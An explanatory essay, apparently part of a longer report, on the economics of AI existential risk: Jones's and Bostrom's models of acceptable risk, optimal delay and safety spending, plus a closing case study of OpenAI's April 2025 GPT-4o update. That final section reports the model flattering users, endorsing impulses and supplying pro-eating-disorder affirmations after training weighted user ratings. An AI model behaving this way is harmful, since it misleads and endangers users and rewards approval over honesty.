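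Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, net of births, and assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year. With $\gamma$ at 2, the planner's total per person is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Infinite consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the limit to 7.1 per cent. The table gives the limit for each of Jones's cases.

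| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones gets a similar one-in-three figure when the danger lasts for as long as the AI runs. Each year of use brings 10 per cent growth and a hazard of 1 per cent. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. Under log utility, that value starts at 6 and reaches 10 only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated risk to 33 per cent. With $\gamma$ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of 4 per cent. If the hazard is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to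 5, below the starting value of 6, so the planner never starts, even with log utility. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up", so the one-in-three figure is a poor guide to what a society with log utility would accept.

Economists usually take $\gamma$ to be 1 or more, and Jones finds the results for lower values unappealing. But evidence on how people value their own lives suggests lower values. Lashkari, a discussant of Jones's later paper, notes that a 10 per cent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 5 to 10 per cent, which implies a $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.8. With Jones's other numbers, 10 per cent growth for ever would then be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. That result seems a good reason to distrust extrapolating from the income studies, which compare people whose incomes differ by modest amounts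 and give little information about a 55-fold rise in consumption or about gambles with everyone's life.

### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cut-offs for acceptable risk when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3 then rise to between 26 and 30 per cent. More consumption adds little to an already comfortable life, but extra years do not lose their value in the same way. The planner weighs them directly against the years a disaster would take away.

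Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite consumption at $\gamma$ of 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not change mortality, because a longer future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would also live longer.

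These figures come from treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones concedes that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the cut-offs. The planner can also choose only between this AI and none. If a narrower system built for medical research could deliver the cures, a possibility Jones raises in later slides, longer lives would no longer justify the larger risk.

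Jones leaves out the option of waiting, although he says it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can still be lowered. His formula can be used to estimate how much a delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and the risk is 2 per cent, which is below the cut-off of 4.9 per cent. A planner who waits one year, while consumption grows at the ordinary 2 per cent, breaks even if the wait lowers the risk by about 0.16 percentage points. If the AI would also halve mortality, the break-even figure is about 0.6 points, because some people who might have lived much longer die during the wait. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even when the risk is below the cut-off, but the cures that raise the cut-off also raise the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting.

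Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice in some cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built a fuller model of the timing.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He compares the risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the risk from AI at 0.3 per cent or higher. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid Covid-19. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that avoiding a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent would have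 been worth 28 per cent of GDP.

A simpler calculation gives the same impression. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a person should pay up to 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). Spread over one or two decades, it comes to 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. However, nobody knows how to eliminate a 1 per cent risk completely by spending money, so Jones adds an assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk.

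In his model a typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ on safety, and chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x)+\bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

where $V$ is the wellbeing from the rest of the person's life and $\beta$ discounts it for the wait. Let $X$ be total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. The remaining risk is

$$\delta=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{X}\right]$$

In Jones's baseline, the initial risk $\delta_0$ is 1 per cent and the danger arrives after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk ($\varphi = 0.5$), and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction ($\xi = 0.5$), lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

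With these numbers, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures leave out future generations, and counting one generation the size of the present one raises the best level to 29.5 per cent.

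Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a value of life between 5 and 15 million dollars. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs. In 33 per cent of runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, more than 310 billion dollars a year.

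### A problem with the 15.8 per cent

The baseline result fails a simple break-even test. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The full programme would cost each person about $134,000 over ten years and lower the risk by 0.33 points, which is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

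The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones values a life in years of consumption, and his equation deducts the cost of safety from one year's income. But he calculates the fall in risk as though people had paid that amount in each of ten years. If people pay in all ten years, the first dollar spent in his baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

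Spending becomes worthwhile if the risk is larger or the money reduces it more effectively. With everything else in the baseline unchanged, spending is worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best policy is to spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Spending would also be worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk if spending a year's GDP removed nine-tenths of the removable risk instead of half. Jones may well be right that society should spend far more than it does, but his simulations share the same equation, so they can't show how robust that conclusion is.

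Lashkari objects on different grounds. Covid-19 was killing identifiable people and the cost of staying at home was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is uncertain what a safety budget would achieve. He suggests also comparing AI with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes, yet on which the United States spends only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. He adds that some AI catastrophes, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands, would kill nobody, so their cost cannot be calculated from a value of life.

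Jones partly avoids Lashkari's doubts about the surveys of AI researchers by setting the baseline risk at 1 per cent, well below the survey median. After the correction for units, though, that baseline no longer justifies any spending.

Lashkari finally objects that Jones's planner makes a single choice with fixed probabilities and so never learns by waiting. He refers to work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who, like Arrow and Fisher, find that going slowly has value when the harm is hard to reverse.

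### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for spending with a much simpler calculation. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

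Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a ten-year programme of precautions costing less than 400 billion dollars. They claim that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. Using the lowest official value of a life, 7 million dollars, and a discount rate of 7 per cent, they value the benefit at 646 billion dollars, of which 517 billion goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with that reduction, a central value of a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is over 8 trillion dollars.

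The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and they can justify that part separately, because the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another outbreak like Covid-19 less likely. There is no comparable record of past AI disasters to support the spending on AI. That spending is at most 10 billion dollars, which on their most cautious figures breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. They put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than 100 million dollars a year.

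This argument supports buying precautions more than it supports delay, which could cost far more than 10 billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley's objection that the longtermist argument goes too far also counts against very costly delays. They expect that a government that fully followed the longtermist argument would cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies to repopulate the earth. It would also regulate new technology so cautiously that people might miss cures for diseases. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because voters would remove any government that tried it, and they think governments should not override citizens' preferences in any case.

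Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should persuade people to care about the distant future, and that governments should spend what people are then willing to pay to protect it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. They believe that limiting spending to what people are willing to pay would sacrifice little safety, because the cheapest and most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

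### Whether faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that growth can itself make the world safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives their formula for the yearly hazard:

$$m=\tilde m\,C^{\varepsilon}x^{\beta}$$

$C$ is total consumption, $x$ is the share of output that society does not set aside for reducing risk, and $\tilde m$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants. The hazard rises with consumption and falls as society sets more aside. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they set more aside. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, which Growiec and Prettner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

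Society has to get through a dangerous middle period in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend heavily on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth makes each year of this period more dangerous but shortens the period. Suppose society will buy enough safety once it is four times as rich. At 2 per cent growth that takes 69 years, and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 6.7 per cent. At 4 per cent growth it takes 35 years, and even if the yearly risk rises to 0.15 per cent, the total is only about 5.1 per cent. Doubling the growth rate raises the total risk only if it more than doubles the yearly risk.

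This argument applies to risk that builds up with time, but not to risk that comes with each advance in capability. It also requires that spending improve safety quickly, which may not happen if alignment research needs years of experiments. Growiec and Prettner add that a failure to coordinate could prevent the shift to safety, and that AI systems might lock in the values on which society acts before anyone recognised the danger. A developer cannot easily use the argument to defend a particular release, because the reduction in risk comes from a whole society deciding to spend more on safety.

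### What would have to be true

There is so little evidence on how well measures work that it may be better to ask how effective a measure would need to be. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

The test can be applied to spending 100 billion dollars a year, which Jones thinks is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that comes to 1 trillion dollars. At 10 million dollars each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth 3,300 trillion, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. It would lower that chance by about 0.01 points at the effectiveness in Jones's baseline, and would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.25 points at the rate Shulman and Thornley claim for their programme.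 The break-even point lies between these two estimates, which differ more than twentyfold, and neither is based on measurements of what safety work has achieved.

### The planner and the developer

No one has the role of Jones's planner, who decides for society as a whole. Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that adapts his equations, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" Jones writes that AI companies' actions hugely affect other people, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. He has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

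People would also disagree about how much risk to accept, which a model with a single planner leaves out. On Jones's figures, with $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it. By the same reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be unusually cautious. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people, which would help to explain why they go ahead.

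A more direct explanation is that a developer that delays can lose its lead, which the planner does not have to count, and can hold back only its own model. Jones described the reasoning to Gilson as a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which each company believes that if it slows down, "whatever happens is going to happen", and that its own presence in the race might make things slightly safer. A company that believes this expects its own delay to reduce the risk by about zero, so no delay passes the break-even test, however many lives are at stake.

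In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) questions whether caution weakens a company's competitive position. He describes the competition as a long contest to accumulate gains from AI, net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, in which good risk management could be an advantage. That is plausible for accidents a company survives and pays for, but a careful company gains nothing over its rivals in a disaster that kills everyone.

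## Nick Bostrom's calculation of how long to delay superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that a *superintelligence*, roughly an AI system far more capable than people at almost all mental work, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and those who die while a developer is still making its system safe never get the benefits it might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as the main harm of delay.

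On this view, delay is itself a large-scale harm. If a superintelligence would end all these deaths, delaying it by three months would lead to about 15.5 million deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance that the superintelligence kills all 8 billion people by about 0.2 percentage points. The harm from delay is smaller if the cures would reach only some people, or if other research would have found them anyway.

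Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rejecting the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient faces a small daily risk of dying that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works it adds many good years. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out.

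### Launching now or never

The simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

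$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and $m_1$ the chance after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

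If the chance of dying is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so $m_1/m_0$ is 40 divided by 1,400. Making life twice as good after the launch raises the cut-off only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

The cut-off is much lower if superintelligence does not abolish ageing. If it adds only 20 years of life, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the cut-off is 33.3 per cent. It rises to 66.7 per cent if life is also twice as good, and to 93.3 per cent if ten times as good. The 33.3 per cent figure is close to Jones's cautious cut-offs for an AI that halves the death rate.

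Bostrom's calculation shows only that the average number of years would rise, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages slightly more than a certain 40. He doesn't call a 97 per cent risk acceptable.

### When to stop waiting

A developer may also be able to wait and make the launch safer. Each year of delay lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die before it happens. The years people live before the launch are few compared with 1,400, so they can be ignored at first. What matters to someone alive today is then the chance of living to see a successful launch. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$, that chance after a wait of $t$ years is

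$$S(t)=e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $S$ stops rising when

$$r\,p=m_0\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the risk at that moment. The left side is the safety gained by waiting another year. The right side is the yearly chance of dying first, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, since someone who dies waiting loses nothing if the launch was going to fail. The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to

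$$p^*=\frac{m_0}{m_0+r}$$

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, and people have a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. Then $p^*$ is 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8 per cent, and the risk falls to that level after about 2.9 years.

| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
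|---|---|---|
| none | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 12.1% | 85.7% |
| 2 years | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 2.9 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 4 years | 2.7% | 88.0% |
| 8 years | 0.4% | 81.6% |

Waiting a little too long does very little harm. The chance is almost the same with a two-year wait as with a four-year wait, although the risk to everyone is nearly three times as high with the two-year wait. Even a wait of more than eight years is better than launching at once. Counting the years people live before the launch lengthens the best wait by only about three weeks.

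Bostrom's own table gives a wait of 2.6 years for what looks like the same case. The figures differ because his 50 per cent rate means that the risk halves each year, which is a continuous rate of about 69 per cent. The risk therefore falls faster and the launch comes sooner, at a risk of about 3.4 per cent.

The assumed death rate has a larger effect. A constant 2.5 per cent a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people will die towards the end of that time, so the real death rate over a delay of a few years is about a third of the model's. Using 0.8 per cent in the example lengthens the best wait from 2.9 years to about five and lowers the risk at launch to about 1.6 per cent.

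Bostrom calculates the best delay for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress. These are some of his results, before any allowance for discounting or quality of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
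| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves quickly, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Even with an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, the best choice is to launch immediately if that risk cannot be reduced, because a one in five chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 280 years of life.

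### Discounting, quality of life and fairness

Like Jones, Bostrom discounts the future in some of his models. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Discounting also lengthens some waits. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk halves each year, discounting hardly changes the best delay.

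The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7 when future years are discounted. But people have to survive the launch to benefit, so at this rate of progress it is never best to launch at a risk above about 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

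Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom adjusts for this using a figure from research on how people value health, which lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. After that wait, a fairly cautious person in the model, who wants to live as long and as well as possible, still accepts a 20.6 per cent chance that the launch kills everyone.

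Some policymakers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and are less able to wait. But if about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, the argument favours a later launch, because the old would gain little while the young could lose the decades they were due. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue extra years because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

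### Fast development, then a short pause

In the calculation so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. But Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), when the system is capable enough to launch but not yet in wide use. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would then slow.

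In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI already exists. The risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25 per cent a year for the next year, by 5 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. A starting risk of 20 per cent falls to about 14 per cent after 0.3 years and to 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. The best time to launch is after 1.3 years, because waiting another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point. The best pause is about 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

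These pauses end exactly when one of Bostrom's assumed periods of progress ends, so they reflect a schedule he chose without any measurements to base it on.

The schedule also explains why Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly. In one example, AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and the risk would fall from 20 per cent by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If people could choose the date, the best plan in the model would be to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years earlier than otherwise. As many people die in a year of delay before AGI exists as in a year of delay afterwards, but the earlier year reduces the risk less. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The comparison assumes that hurrying loses only the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. If developers in a hurry also took shortcuts that left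 the system more dangerous, the advantage of hurrying would shrink.

Bostrom also models a developer that doesn't know its system's starting risk and learns about it from tests. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's actual risk. The developer launches early if the results are good and keeps working if they are bad. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

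### How pauses can go wrong

A real pause may not achieve what the model assumes, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways one could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help more. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects if the pause exempts them. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress afterwards may be sudden and more dangerous. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and then nobody would get the benefits that make a launch worth risking.

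Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. No government has to create an enforcement body, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He also says that it is currently unclear who leads, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be long enough for a pause of 3.6 months, but not for one of 1.3 or 6.3 years.

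A longer pause would therefore need government action. Bostrom worries that a national ban could concentrate power and that a strictly enforced global ban might never end. He is more positive about a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the main computing centres were idle.

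### Counting people who do not exist yet

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reached a very different conclusion about delay by counting everyone who might ever live. An advanced civilisation could spread through space and support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay wastes a huge amount of potential good. But galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last at least a billion, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth at least 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction, or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, by one percentage point. He argued that someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should therefore prioritise safety over speed in technological development.

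Under the stopping rule, the best delay depends heavily on whose interests are counted. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, each year of delay gives a person alive today a 2.5 per cent chance of missing the benefits. For humanity over a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the total. Replacing 2.5 per cent with one billionth in the formula, and changing nothing else, lengthens the best delay from 2.9 years to about 37. The risk at launch is then about two in a billion, a level of safety that no argument could reliably establish.

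The best wait in this example is 37 years rather than millions because the risk falls so fast that almost none of it is left by then. The best wait would shorten to about 14 years if other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ending humanity.

Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, without counting every possible person equally. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who had rebuilt Bostrom's model tested a compromise in which people give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accept 1,008 years can wait 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about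 19 to about 6 per cent. Bostrom's case for a short wait therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight.

Readers disagreed about how much weight people give to future generations. One pointed to falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as signs that people care mainly about those already alive. Another replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified by a painless end to humanity. Both could be right, since people can care whether humanity survives without caring how many people live in the distant future.

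### Objections to the assumed benefits

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's analysis older people should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than younger people should. Bostrom insists that his models do not by themselves support any policy, but he recommends moving quickly towards AGI, which is hard to read as neutral.

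Many of the objections concern the 1,400 years of life that the calculation assumes everyone would get. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome, but one reader feared that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Giving such outcomes a negative value would lower every cut-off.

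Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch would change if people could live longer without superintelligence. If medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, he says, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now, since most people alive today could expect to see it. He also tries a scenario in which the death rate falls to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years as soon as AGI exists, before it is launched. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results in effect treat it as impossible. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to put any pause as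 late as possible.

Supporters answered that the deaths are real even if the size of the benefit is uncertain. One wrote that an AI pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. He admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Critics said the delay would withhold a benefit rather than cause harm, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. He replied that someone who stops a surgeon from operating at gunpoint does harm the patient. By his argument, a government ban on development is harder to justify than a company's choice to wait, though the same number of people may die.

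### Safety progress, consent and the timing of a pause

The assumed rate of safety progress affects the result as much as the assumed benefits do. With a 50 per cent starting risk and no discounting, the best choice is to launch now if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, and to wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth. One reader called an immediate launch at 50 per cent risk absurd, particularly since people might preserve their brains at death in the hope that a later superintelligence could revive them. Bostrom's calculation doesn't include that option. He replied that few people have ever chosen preservation, even though the technology may already work.

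Slow progress is also weak evidence that waiting is useless. Researchers who make little headway on one approach may find a better one, and the model can represent that only through its fixed schedule of progress.

Jan Kulveit objected to the comparison with surgery because it leaves out the patient's wishes. A patient decides whether to have the operation, but the calculation can favour a launch that most people would refuse. Many people want their children to grow up, or want humanity to continue, more than they want very long lives. Bostrom replied that the trade-offs are worth analysing whoever makes the decision, and that those who make it are unlikely to be the people with the best claim to. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on the result, because people who refused the launch would still face its risks, unlike a patient who refuses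 surgery.

Another reader pressed the point by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also be read as the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the others can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the certain killing, and the reader argued that the gamble is worse because survivors of the killing could rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that random killing would also create great inequality between the survivors and the dead.

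A critic of the paper argued that Bostrom's warning against pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but seems unlikely to apply in 2026. He added that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would last until there was broad agreement to lift it. In his view, several of the other dangers Bostrom describes, such as cheating or secret work, would mean that the pause had failed, not that a successful one was a mistake.

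The dispute depends on how much progress safety researchers can make before AGI exists. On Bostrom's figures, a four-year pause now, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year, would lower a 20 per cent risk to about 16 per cent. A pause of less than four months after AGI arrives would lower it to about 14 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, an early pause is a poor use of time. But the later pause only happens if developers recognise that AGI has arrived and stop. One reader compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and braking at the last possible second.

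## The over-agreeable GPT-4o: repairing a model already in mass use

The bomb physicists, Jones and Bostrom all weighed a single event that might kill everyone. A fault in a consumer product can also do harm on a societal scale if the product has enough users, even when it harms only a tiny fraction of them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulses. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days but did not permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

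AI researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. Some of the results were silly, as when a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Others were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

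### How the training changed

OpenAI makes each update by training an existing model further. The model writes answers to prompts, several *reward signals* score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

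Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' feedback gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63, if feedback has a tenth of the total weight, but the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, if feedback has four-tenths. Once feedback passes a third of the weight, training pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

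OpenAI's accounts don't state how much weight it gave each consideration. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, published a few days before the longer one, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which fits the same explanation.

### Why the launch went ahead

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did the *A/B test*, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

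None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing too readily. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust good scores or a few people's impressions. It launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

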